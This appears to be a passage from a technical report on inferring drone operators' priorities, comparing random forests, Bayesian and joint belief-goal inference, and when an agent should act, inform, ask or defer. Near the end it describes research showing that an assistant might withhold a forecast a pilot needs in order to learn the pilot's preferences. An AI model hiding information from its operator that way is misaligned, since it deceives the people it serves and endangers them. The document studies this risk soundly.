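*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) shows how much a classifier's score can depend on whether its training data include other versions of the flight programs used to test it. The paper examines *AeroIntent* (2026), a benchmark in which software watches a simulated drone and decides whether it is passing through, observing, testing a boundary, attacking or escaping. The data contain 22 flight programs, each shown with eight combinations of aircraft and payload. A classifier that used the drone's movement across the image was right 94.3 per cent of the time when the training data included other versions of the same program. When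 Su and Zhang held out every version of a program, accuracy fell to 40.8 per cent. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 27.3 per cent.

That benchmark concerns drones seen from outside, so the size of the drop may not carry over to estimating an operator's priorities. But Schneider's split resembles the easier test. His data would allow a harder one, in which the forest trains on two of the missions and is scored on the third. He could also leave out one operator at a time.

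### The missing baseline

An estimator could beat the band of disagreement just by averaging several people's rankings, without using any information about the situation. Averaging removes some of each person's peculiarities, so the result is often closer to a given operator's ranking than another individual's ranking would be. Suppose one operator ranks three goals A, B, C, and two colleagues each swap a different pair of neighbours, giving A, C, B and B, A, C. The Borda average of the colleagues' rankings is A, B, C, which matches the first operator's ranking exactly.

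To test for this, the designers could average all the training rankings once and use that fixed ranking as the estimate for every moment of every test mission. Schneider's dissertation does not report this test.

A fixed list might do quite well. Operators usually gave high ranks to keeping custody, staying manoeuvrable and maximising mission effects, and low ranks to time on station and reaching the target on time. Suppose an operator always kept the first three goals in the top three places and the last two at the bottom. A fixed list that put the right goals in each group but ordered each group at random would have an average divergence of only 0.22. Real operators were far less regular, so the true figure would be higher, but it could still be close to the forest's 0.40 to 0.45.

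Several simple baselines would help to separate the possible explanations:

| Baseline | What beating it would show |
|---|---|
| One average ranking for every situation | The estimator uses the situation |
| The average ranking at the same point in the same script | It uses more than its place in the script |
| The operator's average ranking from other missions | It follows changes as well as personal habits |
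| The operator's stated top goal, followed by the average order | It adds something to what the operator has stated |

Designers could also score an estimate by the plan it leads to. *A Measure to Match Robot Plans to Human Intent* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2020) represents a person's intent as a set of target scores for a robot's route and measures how far those targets have to drop before the route meets them. Suppose an operator wants at least 0.9 for speed and 0.1 for stealth, and the route scores 0.92 and 0.25. The enemies then move away, and the scores become 0.90 and 0.70. The route still meets both targets, so neither has to drop. Cosine similarity, a common measure that compares the proportions of the two sets of scores, would fall from 0.99 to 0.85 and could make the robot replan unnecessarily.

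Shaikh and Goodrich found that their measure's ranking of routes correlated with the average judgement of 50 online participants. A similar approach in a drone study would not count a ranking error if the autopilot still chose an acceptable speed and route.

### A lost link and a generator failure

Two of the forest's errors show what can go wrong when an agent has more data than an operator can keep in mind. In one flight of the third mission, the operator briefly lost the control link to the aircraft. Divergence rose sharply because the estimate did not follow the operator's change in priorities. Schneider checked the data and found that the 113 features did not include link status, so the forest had no direct evidence of a failure that the operator almost certainly noticed.

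The generator failed during one flight of the second mission. The features fully recorded the failure, but the estimate again did not adjust, and divergence rose. In this case the agent had the relevant information but did not use it effectively.

The dissertation does not establish why, but the forest's design suggests possible reasons. A generator failure is short, so it produces few training examples, and it occurs in only one of the three scripts. Training also selects each tree's questions using only the top goal. If a failure makes an operator move a goal from seventh place to second, that change gives no basis for adding a question about the generator. Averaging across 25 trees could also hide a correct response from a few of them.

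A list of the features that appear in the trees would not reveal this kind of problem, because the best model used 97 per cent of its features in at least one question. Under Su and Zhang's stricter definition, software uses a piece of information only if changing that information alone changes the output. An engineer could apply this to the forest by switching the generator from working to failed in a recorded description and checking whether the ranking changes. The test is quick and would work for any event that designers expect to affect an operator's priorities.

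A similar problem may have affected the radio and chat data. The forest seldom used features such as the voice channel or the sender of a chat message. Schneider thinks the forest could not represent such infrequent data effectively. This is a serious weakness for an intent estimator, because orders and requests often arrive by radio or chat.

### Other ways to estimate intent

A different algorithm might handle such events better. Schneider suggests deep learning, but a more flexible algorithm would also find it easier to memorise 131 rankings from seven people. The main alternatives rely on different kinds of knowledge, which affects how they would respond to an unfamiliar event:

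| Method | What it needs in advance | Likely response to a failure that is new to it |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Past situations with the operators' rankings | Treats the situation like the most similar ones in its data |
| Bayesian inference | Possible goals, and how people act when they have each one | Changes its estimate if the operator's actions fit another goal better |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Records of skilled operators' choices | Applies the priorities it learned before the failure |
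| Language model | A description in words or images | Uses general knowledge of such failures, but may not know this crew's habits |

**Bayesian inference** starts with a probability for each goal and updates it after every action. Suppose a pilot is equally likely to want to save fuel or to arrive on time. Pilots who want to save fuel slow down 60 per cent of the time, and those who want to arrive on time do so 10 per cent of the time. If the pilot slows down, the probability of wanting to save fuel rises to

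0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 86 per cent.

The result includes a measure of uncertainty, unlike a single ranking from the forest, but it depends on the assumed reasons for slowing down. If the pilot slowed down because of an air traffic control instruction on a radio channel the agent could not interpret, the action would not be evidence about fuel, but the agent would still calculate 86 per cent. In practice, designers also cannot specify how pilots would act under each of the 362,880 possible rankings.

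**Inverse reinforcement learning** infers the priorities that would explain a person's behaviour. The algorithm tries a set of weights for those priorities, predicts what someone with those weights would do, compares the prediction with what the person did, and adjusts the weights. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites its success in predicting vehicle movements for self-driving cars. There seem to be few, if any, published tests of the method on the changing priorities of drone crews or other operators.

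The central difficulty is that several sets of priorities can produce the same behaviour (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). Suppose a pilot chooses a slower, covered route over a faster, exposed one, and both use the same amount of fuel. The choice suggests that the pilot cares about exposure, but it does not show how much the pilot cares about saving fuel.

Behaviour can also hide what a person wanted. *The Discontent with Intent Estimation In-the-Wild* (Hung, Li and colleagues, 2024) warns against systems that count an intention only if it was carried out, giving the example of people who wanted to speak but never did. A pilot who wanted to save fuel but had to hurry would leave only a record of hurrying. Asking operators to rank their goals avoids this problem.

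**Language models** can add common sense about what people are likely to want. *Casper* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 13 people who steered a household robot by remote control. A model that can interpret images listed the tasks the person might be attempting, then used the robot's recent movements to choose one. If the person confirmed the choice, the robot completed the task by itself.

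| Method | Successful tasks | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| The person controls everything | 76.4% | 256 seconds |
| Software assumes the nearest object is the target | 40.3% | 248 seconds |
| Bayesian inference from the gripper's movement | 45.0% | 253 seconds |
| Vision-language model | 88.9% | 219 seconds |

People did worse with the two simpler kinds of assistance than with none, because wrong guesses wasted their time and effort. In one case, the simpler software inferred that a person wanted to pour pasta into a box of sweetener, because the gripper had moved closer to the box than to the pan.

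The comparison does not show that Bayesian inference is a poor method in general, because the version in the user study judged a person's goal only by the gripper's distance from each object and had no knowledge of what people do with pasta. A second version, which also used the joystick commands, performed about as well on recorded movements. Liu and colleagues define intent as a skill and an object, such as pouring into a pan, which is *what* intent. They note that the system does not yet support preferences about the style of a movement. Their results therefore do not show whether a language model could rank a drone pilot's priorities.

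The two approaches can work together. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a person and a robot build something together, but the robot is not given the person's target design. A language model predicts what the person would do under each possible target. The software compares these predictions with the person's actual moves and messages, then updates the probability of each target. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a similar method and compares calculating the final update with prompting the language model for it. For a drone crew, such a system could use the language model to predict what pilots would do after a generator failure, even if no training flight had included one.

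A language model could also read the chat messages and transcribed radio calls that the forest seldom used. One objection is that language models are slow. *End-to-End Voice Intent Recognition for Spontaneous Human-Drone Interaction with Naive Users* (2026) puts their delay at four to eight seconds, which is too slow for steering a drone by voice. The paper's own smaller system was 82 per cent accurate against labels that the researchers had corrected manually, because pilots sometimes did something different from what they had just said. A delay of several seconds would matter less for a list of priorities, which may stay the same for minutes at a time.

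## Separating what the operator wants from what the operator does not know

A pilot is flying straight towards a storm that the agent has detected. The pilot may care more about arriving on time than about avoiding bad weather, or may not have noticed the storm. An agent that assumes the pilot sees everything in its own data will consider only the first explanation. If the pilot has not noticed the storm, the agent will wrongly infer that the pilot is willing to fly through it to arrive on time.

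An agent with more information has more chances to make this mistake, because the operator can appear to disregard any fact that only the agent has. The error can also affect later decisions. If the agent records this pilot as someone who accepts risk to save time, the planned route may pass closer to the next storm as well.

### The storm example

Suppose the agent starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that the pilot puts arrival time first or puts safety first. It also has estimates of how often each kind of pilot would fly straight on:

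| Pilot's priority | If the pilot knows about the storm | If the pilot does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival time first | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Safety first | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The pilot flies straight on. If the agent assumes that the pilot knows about the storm, the probability of "arrival time first" rises to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90.

Now suppose the agent estimates only a 0.3 chance that the pilot knows. A pilot who puts safety first would then fly straight on with probability 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66, and the result is

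0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.66) ≈ 0.58.

The pilot's action has told the agent very little about priorities. The full result covers four combinations:

| | Knows about the storm | Does not know | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival time first | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Safety first | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Total | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

(The totals use unrounded figures.) The chance that the pilot knows about the storm has fallen from 0.30 to 0.19 because some pilots who knew would have turned away.

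A warning might then raise the probability that the pilot is aware of the danger to 0.95. A pilot who puts safety first would now continue with probability 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14. The probability of "arrival time first" rises from 0.58 to about 0.90 if the pilot decides to continue after the warning, and falls to about 0.14 if the pilot turns away. The agent that assumed awareness also reached 0.90, but without evidence that the pilot was ignoring a known danger.

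The second choice has to be a real one. A pilot who flies on for a few seconds while reading the warning has not made a choice yet. If the storm is still 80 miles away, even a very cautious pilot may see no need to turn, so the 0.1 in the table would be far too low.

Repeated observations make the error worse. Schneider's software produced a new description of the flight every four seconds. If an agent treated five descriptions of straight flight as five separate choices by an informed pilot, its odds in favour of "arrival time first" would reach 9⁵, or 59,049 to 1, after 20 seconds. An agent that allowed a 0.7 chance that the pilot was unaware throughout would not put the probability of "arrival time first" above 1 / (1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.59, however long the pilot flew straight, because an unaware pilot who puts safety first would keep going too.

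### Inferring goals and beliefs together

The general remedy is to explain each action by what the operator believed at the time, and to estimate the belief and the goal together:

P(goal, belief | action) ∝ P(action | goal, belief) × P(belief | what the operator could see) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The software calculates the right-hand side for every combination of goal and belief, then scales the results so they add up to 1. This version assumes the operator's goal does not affect what the operator notices.

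*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) uses a fuller version that also treats the state of the world as uncertain. This helps when the agent's own data may be wrong, for example if the storm is a false radar return. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) extends the calculation to a sequence of actions, each of which depends on what the person believed just before it. A turn that the pilot began before a warning is therefore not evidence of how the pilot responded to it.

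Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. In one animated scenario, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. He can see a Korean truck, but walks past it to look at a parking space behind a building. He finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he most wanted Mexican food and expected to find it behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

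Sixteen participants watched 73 such scenarios. They rated how much the student wanted each kind of food and what he had expected to find. The researchers compared these ratings with the predictions of four models, where a correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement:

| Model | Correlation for wants | Correlation for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Infers wants and beliefs together | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Assumes the student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
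| Ignores the effort of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Uses simple rules about direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The model that assumed full knowledge was worse at predicting participants' judgements of what the student wanted, as well as what he believed. This supports the point of the storm example, that misjudging what someone knows leads to misjudging what they want. The simple movement rules predicted judgements of the student's beliefs about as well as the full model did, though the researchers had fitted those rules to the participants' ratings.

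However, these correlations show only how well the models matched observers' opinions. The student was a triangle on a screen, so it had no real wants or beliefs. A similar test with drone crews would have to compare the software's estimates with what the pilots knew and wanted.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a character who takes a long route past a closed noodle shop to a vegetarian café. He may have wanted noodles without knowing that the shop was closed. He may also have chosen the long route to avoid the temptation of a doughnut shop on the shorter one. If he did not expect the noodle shop to be open, his route is not evidence of how much he likes noodles, just as the route of a pilot unaware of a storm is not evidence of how much the pilot fears storms.

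When 40 people wrote explanations of this route, the three most common types were the three that the model rated highest. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above resisting temptation for both the people and the model. Evans and colleagues conclude that a few actions are often not enough to identify a single set of preferences. An estimator should therefore keep several explanations open instead of reporting the most likely one as certain.

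People may also fail to do what they most want for reasons other than ignorance. In another experiment, 50 participants saw a character choose a doughnut shop twice and the vegetarian café once. The model gave a 59 per cent chance that he preferred the café and had twice given in to temptation. Of the participants, 54 per cent agreed, with a margin of error of seven percentage points, so they may have been evenly divided. A tired pilot who keeps an inefficient speed because changing it takes effort might be just as hard to interpret.

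These experiments had only a few possible beliefs, but a drone pilot could be unaware of any of hundreds of facts. Ten facts, each known or unknown, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) avoids a similar growth in combinations by keeping separate probabilities for the location of each object. The same method would need only ten probabilities for the pilot's ten facts, but it would ignore the connection between facts on the same screen. For example, a pilot who has not opened the weather page has probably missed everything on it.

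*AutoToM* (2025) describes software that proposes which goals, beliefs and other mental variables a case requires, then adjusts its model. Designers could also limit the variables themselves by leaving out beliefs that would not affect the operator's decision. For example, an agent does not need to estimate whether a pilot knows about a storm behind the aircraft, because knowing would not change the pilot's route.

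### Mistaken beliefs about how a vehicle responds

An operator can know every relevant fact about the surroundings and still misjudge what the controls will do. For example, a pilot might descend too late because she thinks a heavily loaded drone slows down as quickly as a light one. An agent with accurate data on the drone's performance might infer that she wanted to arrive high and fast.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a method for this kind of mistake:

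1. The software watches a person perform tasks with known goals and finds the physical rules under which their actions make the most sense.
2. In a new task, it uses those rules to work out where the person is trying to go.
3. It chooses the control input that will get the vehicle there under the real rules.

The researchers first tested their method on simulated users whose mistaken beliefs they had chosen. A standard method that assumed the users' beliefs were correct learned the wrong preferences. When the researchers gave it the beliefs their software had learned, it recovered the preferences accurately. This is direct evidence that preferences and beliefs can be separated. However, the simulated users acted sensibly on their beliefs, as their method assumes, and real pilots will do so less consistently.

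Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which they fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They often crashed, playing as though gravity were weaker than it was. The software calculated that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. With its help, players succeeded significantly more often. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7.

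The better landings do not prove that the software had correctly inferred the players' beliefs, because the software also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30 per cent. The lower speed would help a player who understood gravity but reacted too slowly. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the real rules and still plan with a simpler version because it takes less mental effort.

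The tasks with known goals are essential. When Reddy and colleagues estimated preferences and beliefs at the same time in simulation, the result was better than random but much worse than when they learned the beliefs first. They used several tasks with known goals because one is not enough. If the software only has data on someone heading for one landing site, a belief that any input leads there would explain all of that person's actions.

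Drone squadrons could do something similar in training. An instructor could tell pilots to put safety first in some simulated missions and arrival time first in others. If a pilot under orders to put safety first flies into a storm, the likely reason is what the pilot knew or expected. These missions would help the squadron estimate how often pilots miss storms, and the agent could use that estimate on flights where it does not know the pilot's priorities.

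### When the operator knows more

Joint inference can also help an agent that has less information than the operator. Suppose the agent has no record of danger ahead, but the pilot turns sharply off the planned route. If the agent trusts its own data, it may decide that the pilot no longer cares about the schedule. With joint inference, it could instead treat the turn as evidence of something it has not detected.

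For example, the agent might start with a 5 per cent chance that the pilot knows of a threat missing from its data. Say pilots turn sharply off their route 80 per cent of the time when they know of such a threat and 2 per cent of the time otherwise. After a sharp turn, the chance of a threat rises to

0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 68 per cent.

Baker and colleagues tested a similar inference in a second experiment. Participants knew which food a character preferred but could not see where three food carts were parked. They watched him search and judged where each cart was. Across 19 scenarios, the model that allowed for his limited view correlated at 0.91 with their judgements, compared with 0.63 for the model that assumed full knowledge. This inference depends on knowing what the character wants. Similarly, a pilot's sharp turn is weaker evidence of a threat if the pilot may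 have received a new destination.

Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*, measured how software that learns from an expert is affected when the expert has more information. A simulated learner had to leave a maze quickly but could detect only the walls next to it. When the expert could see the whole maze, the learner's score was 57 per cent lower than when the expert's view was also limited. If the learner could remember some of its earlier observations, the drop was 18 per cent. Requiring the learner to avoid the maze's traps with at least 90 per cent probability almost removed the effect.

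In another test, someone drove a simulated ground robot to a destination ten times. The driver preferred roads, then grass, and liked gravel least, but often crossed gravel anyway. Software that learned only from these drives failed to avoid gravel, while software that also had a rule against it succeeded. In such cases, one clear instruction can correct a preference that software has learned wrongly from many examples. The limits in Schneider's design, such as a minimum safe altitude, could serve the same purpose.

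These scores measure how well the learner performed, not whether it correctly identified the expert's priorities. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021), an earlier version of the work, points out that the two can differ. A learner that knows exactly what the expert wants may still act differently because it lacks the expert's information.

### Requests and rankings that rest on a mistake

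Asking the operator to state a goal does not remove the problem, because people also base their requests on what they believe. *BASIS* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who sees an error message about a missing software package and asks an assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment that cannot use it. Reinstalling it would follow the request without fixing the program. The assistant has to infer the mistaken belief, then switch to the correct environment.

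A network analyst could make a similar mistake by telling an agent to block an address because it looks like an attacker's. If the address belongs to the organisation's own backup service, blocking it would harm the data the analyst wants to protect. But the analyst may know something the agent does not, for instance that an intruder has taken over the backup service. A conflict between the request and the agent's data is evidence that one of them is wrong, and the agent should not assume it is the request.

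Rankings have the same weakness, because an operator who has not noticed a generator failure will rank his priorities as if the generator were working. Schneider's forest, which learned from such rankings, had no separate estimate of what each operator knew. If operators in the training missions often missed a failure, the forest could learn that operators do not change their priorities when one occurs. It would be unable to distinguish operators who missed the failure from those who knew about it and decided to keep their priorities.

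This also makes "the operator's priorities" ambiguous, since the phrase could mean the priorities the operator would state now or those the operator would have after learning about the failure. An estimator trained on rankings predicts the stated priorities. To predict the informed ones, designers need rankings from operators who have shown that they know what has happened.

### Why behaviour may not be enough

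In the storm example, three of the four combinations of priority and awareness predict straight flight with the same probability, 0.9. Observing more straight flight therefore cannot help the agent distinguish a pilot who puts arrival time first from one who puts safety first but is unaware of the storm. The agent's judgment between these two depends on its starting assumptions, including the 0.3 chance that the pilot is aware.

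The same problem arises when people have many more choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with ten situations and three possible actions. Complete knowledge of a person's behaviour gives 20 independent numbers, but by the paper's count, that person's preferences, beliefs about what each action will lead to, and concern for the future involve 321 unknowns. Different combinations of these can fit the behaviour perfectly and still predict different choices when conditions change.

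Researchers therefore have to make an assumption. They can assume, for example, that people's beliefs match reality, which economists call rational expectations. An agent that assumes this and treats its own data as reality makes the error in the storm example. Researchers can also treat the goal as known. The paper describes a study in which researchers assumed that professional tennis players wanted to win each game they served, then used the players' choices to infer what they believed about where to serve.

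A third approach is to watch people under different conditions. The paper cites a proof that researchers can recover someone's preferences, apart from an arbitrary constant, if they observe that person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects. The proof relies on assumptions about the person's beliefs and rationality. A warning changes what the operator knows, not the environment, but it helps for a similar reason. Hypotheses that predicted the same action before the warning predict different actions after it.

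Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even unlimited observation is not enough to infer what people want if the observer assumes nothing about how they turn preferences into actions. Suppose a pilot always avoids storms. The explanation that the pilot wants to avoid them and chooses sensibly predicts every flight just as well as the explanation that the pilot wants to enter them and always does the opposite of what would achieve that.

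Choosing the simpler explanation doesn't separate what operators want from what they don't know, because an explanation that reverses their goals needs a computer program of about the same length. An observer has to add assumptions that don't come from behaviour alone. Some of these are reasonable for drone crews. Schneider assumes that operators are trained and want the mission to succeed, which rules out a pilot who tries to enter storms and keeps failing. But this assumption doesn't show whether a competent pilot has seen the storm, which is a more common problem for the agent.

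An agent may be unable to tell exactly what an operator wants even if it knows exactly what the operator saw and believed. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows this for AI systems that learn from human feedback. The same problem would arise if a drone pilot's display used one symbol for both heavy rain and hail, and the pilot thought the two were equally likely. The agent could infer from the pilot's routes how much the pilot wants to avoid rain and hail on average, but not how much worse the pilot considers hail.

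Inferring what a pilot wants from past flights is particularly hard for an agent with better sensors than the pilot has. If the agent can tell rain from hail, it needs to know how the pilot would treat each one. But the pilot's display shows them as the same, so the pilot has never had to choose between them. More data from flights with that display would not help. The pilot would have to answer a question about hail or fly with a display that shows the difference.

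### Finding out what the operator knows

The agent therefore needs evidence of what the operator knows as well as what the operator does. The main sources have different weaknesses:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Display log | The weather page was open, and for how long | Whether the pilot looked at it |
| Gaze | The pilot's eyes reached the storm symbol | Whether the pilot understood that the storm was on the route |
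| Acknowledgement | The pilot responded to a warning | Whether the pilot read it properly or responded from habit |
| Answer to a question | What the pilot says about the storm now | What the pilot knew before the question |

Weak evidence can still be useful if the agent gives it the right weight. Suppose 80 per cent of pilots who know about a storm have looked at the weather page in the last two minutes, compared with 20 per cent of those who do not know. If the pilot has looked, the probability that the pilot knows rises from 0.30 to 0.63. If the pilot then flies straight on, the probability of "arrival time first" is 0.70, compared with 0.58 without the gaze data and 0.90 if the agent treats a look as proof that the pilot knows.

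Gaze can also depend on priorities. Pilots who put safety first probably check the weather more often. If half of them know about the storm, compared with one in ten of those who put arrival time first, average awareness is still 0.3. But the probability that a pilot who flies straight on puts arrival time first is now 0.64, because safety-first pilots are more likely to have seen the storm and turned away. To make this correction, designers would need data on both kinds of pilot.

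In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026), a robot estimates what a person knows by working out what has been in their view. In the main simulation, a person comes home to find that most objects have moved, and a robot follows the person through the house. When the robot can see the person, it estimates their gaze direction from their hips and shoulders, because head direction is unreliable at that distance. When it loses sight of the person, it assumes a likely path and adds the objects along that path to its estimate.

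The robot then compares its own map with its estimate of the person's map. If the person wants to cook, a language model selects the misplaced objects that matter for cooking so the robot can mention them. *MindHelper* (2026) also describes a robot that infers a person's false belief and checks whether that belief is keeping them from completing a task.

Kolb and colleagues estimate only whether someone knows which objects are present and where they are. Their simulated person perceived objects perfectly, so the test could not measure how often real people look at something without noticing it. The robot's own map could also be wrong, and an agent that relied on it would then conclude that a well-informed person had a false belief.

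It is easier to track the gaze of someone at a control station than of someone walking round a house, because the displays stay in place and the software can record what each one shows. But even accurate eye tracking would not reveal what the person understood. On the USS Vincennes, a display log would have shown that the correct altitude was on the adviser's console when he passed on the false report of a descent.

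Understanding also includes what the operator expects to happen. A pilot may recognise the storm but expect it to drift away before the aircraft arrives. This pilot will behave like one who is unaware of the storm. The agent should therefore estimate whether the pilot believes the route is dangerous, since that belief would make a cautious pilot turn.

An acknowledgement is usually better evidence than a glance, but how much better depends on what the pilot had to do to give it. A pilot who repeats "storm on your route in ten minutes" has shown more understanding than one who presses a button to clear a message. If the button press raises the probability of awareness only to 0.6, a fresh choice to continue gives a 0.75 probability of "arrival time first", compared with 0.90 when the probability of awareness is 0.95.

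Asking the pilot directly can be the fastest way to tell the explanations apart. The agent could ask, "Are you continuing through the storm to arrive on time?" If the pilot answers, "What storm?", the earlier decision to fly straight was not evidence of a preference for speed. But a pilot who says yes may just be agreeing with the suggestion. A more neutral question, such as "What is your plan for the weather ahead?", lets the pilot mention an expected change in the storm or an order the agent missed.

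*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical reason to give people a way to state their preferences. It analyses an assistant and a person who want the same result but observe different things, where only the person knows what that result is. If the person chooses whatever looks best at the time, the assistant may sometimes do better by hiding information and watching the choice to learn the person's preferences.

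For example, a forecast might show that one route is both faster and safer. Every pilot would choose that route, so the agent would learn nothing about the pilot's priorities. Without the forecast, the pilot might have to choose between speed and safety, and the agent could learn which matters more to them. Emmons and colleagues proved that this reason for hiding information disappears if the person can communicate their preferences directly. Their result concerns idealised decision-makers, but it shows why an agent rewarded only for learning from behaviour could withhold a forecast that the pilot needs.

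If the agent mentions the storm in a question, it also tells the pilot about the storm. The agent therefore has to keep two estimates of what the pilot knows, one for before the question and one for after it. If it applies the later estimate to the earlier part of the flight, it will again conclude that the pilot chose to fly into the storm.

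## Deciding whether the agent should act, inform, ask or defer

An agent that detects a storm ahead may estimate a 58 per cent chance that the pilot puts arrival time before safety. What the agent should do also depends on how much time is left. The estimate could justify asking the pilot if the storm is ten minutes away, but there may be no time to ask if it is ten seconds away.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) lists the main problems with software that takes actions for its user. They include guessing the user's goals poorly, ignoring the costs and benefits of an action, and acting at a bad time. A better estimate of intent would not fix the last two problems.

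### Four options

The agent can act on its estimate of the operator's intent, inform the operator of a missing fact, ask what the operator wants, or defer by following the order as given. In the storm example, deferring means flying the planned route.

| Option | What the agent does about the storm | When it works well | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Turns or flies on, depending on its estimate | Time is short and the pilot can easily undo the action | The estimate is wrong |
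| Inform | Tells the pilot about the storm | The pilot lacks the fact and has time to use it | The pilot misses the message |
| Ask | Asks what the pilot plans to do | Only the pilot knows, and the answer would change what the agent does | The question distracts the pilot, or the answer comes too late |
| Defer | Keeps to the planned route | The pilot knows something the agent does not, or the agent's data may be wrong | The order rests on a mistake |

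Researchers also use "defer" to mean handing a decision to someone else. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from asking for clarification, where the agent gets an answer but keeps control. In either case, the agent's own uncertainty is not enough to justify involving the operator, because the outcome also depends on how well the operator would decide. For example, a pilot who has not seen the storm may confidently make the wrong choice.

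### What each option is worth

To compare the options, a designer can give each outcome a score. Suppose a choice that fits the pilot's priority is worth 10 points and an unwanted detour is worth 0. Flying into the storm is worth −20 if the pilot puts safety first. If *p* is the probability that the pilot puts arrival time first, then on average

flying on is worth 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), and a detour is worth 10(1 − *p*).

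Asking subtracts 4 points for the interruption and delay, so its value is 10 − 4 = 6 if the answer always leads to the right choice.

| | Agent that assumes the pilot knows about the storm (*p* = 0.90) | Agent that allows for the pilot not knowing (*p* = 0.58) |
|---|---|---|
| Fly on | 7.0 | −2.6 |
| Take a detour | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| Ask | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The first agent flies on and the second asks. If 0.58 is the correct probability, flying on is worth −2.6, which is 8.6 points less than asking. Because the first agent is wrong about what the pilot knew, it also skips the question that would have revealed its mistake.

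With these scores, asking is best when *p* is between 0.40 and about 0.87. The range depends on the scores. If the pilot is busy and asking takes 6 points off the score, it is worth only 4, so the second agent should take the detour. If the storm could destroy the aircraft and flying into it scored −200, flying on would be worth −11 even when *p* is 0.90, and both agents should ask. Designers would have to get such scores from operators and commanders, who may disagree about them.

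A warning may cost less than a question because the pilot does not have to reply. Suppose it costs 2 points and 95 per cent of pilots take it in. If those pilots then choose correctly and the rest fly on, the warning is worth

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−2.6) − 2 ≈ 7.4,

which is better than asking. If only 60 per cent take it in, the warning is worth about 3.0 and the agent should ask instead.

A warning also lets the pilot combine the agent's information with facts the agent lacks, such as another crew's report that the storm is weakening. On the USS Vincennes, software that compared the crew's spoken reports with the radar data could have pointed out that the airliner was climbing. It would not have had to guess what the captain wanted.

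An agent cannot pass on everything the operator does not know. A useful test for whether to report a fact is whether it could change the operator's decision. Most alerts in a network defence centre fail this test.

### Questions that would change the action

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that uses a language model to make this kind of comparison. The assistant lists what the user might want, simulates the user's answers to a possible question, and estimates how much better its action would be after each answer. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the user's time and effort.

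This differs from asking whatever would reduce uncertainty most. A route planner may be unable to predict whether the pilot prefers to pass a storm on the left or the right. If restricted airspace blocks the left side, the pilot's answer would remove that uncertainty without changing the route.

In tests on planning household tasks, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the user's preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent, although it asked roughly five times as many questions. The assistant also did around six percentage points better than one that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask less as the researchers increased the models' reasoning effort, so designers can't rely on more reasoning alone to make an agent ask when it should. A language model played the user, so the tests do not show how a busy person would react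 to the questions.

Asking is less useful if the user can easily correct the agent afterwards. In a question-answering test that allowed corrections, Nguyen-Hien's assistant often calculated that it would do no worse by answering first. An autopilot could similarly start a gentle turn away from the storm, announce the reason and let the pilot cancel the turn. If cancelling deducts 2 points, the result is worth 8 for a pilot who puts arrival time first and 10 for one who puts safety first. At *p* = 0.58 the average is about 8.8, compared with 6 for asking.

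This only works if the agent turns first. If it flies on and waits for a correction, a pilot who has not noticed the storm will not make one. The turn also has to be easy to undo in practice. If it takes the camera off a compound for 20 seconds and someone leaves then, cancelling the turn will not recover what the camera missed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* makes the related point that handing over a decision can achieve most before the agent commits to an action and may achieve less as side effects build up.

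### Waiting for an answer

The aircraft keeps flying towards the storm while the agent waits. Suppose the agent has one minute left in which to turn safely, and will turn if the pilot has not answered by then. With probability *h* the answer comes in time. At *p* = 0.58, asking is better than turning immediately only if

10*h* + 4.2(1 − *h*) − 4 > 4.2,

which means *h* has to be above about 69 per cent. The agent therefore needs an estimate of how quickly the pilot will respond, as well as a default action. It could say, "Storm ahead. Turning left in 40 seconds unless you want to continue."

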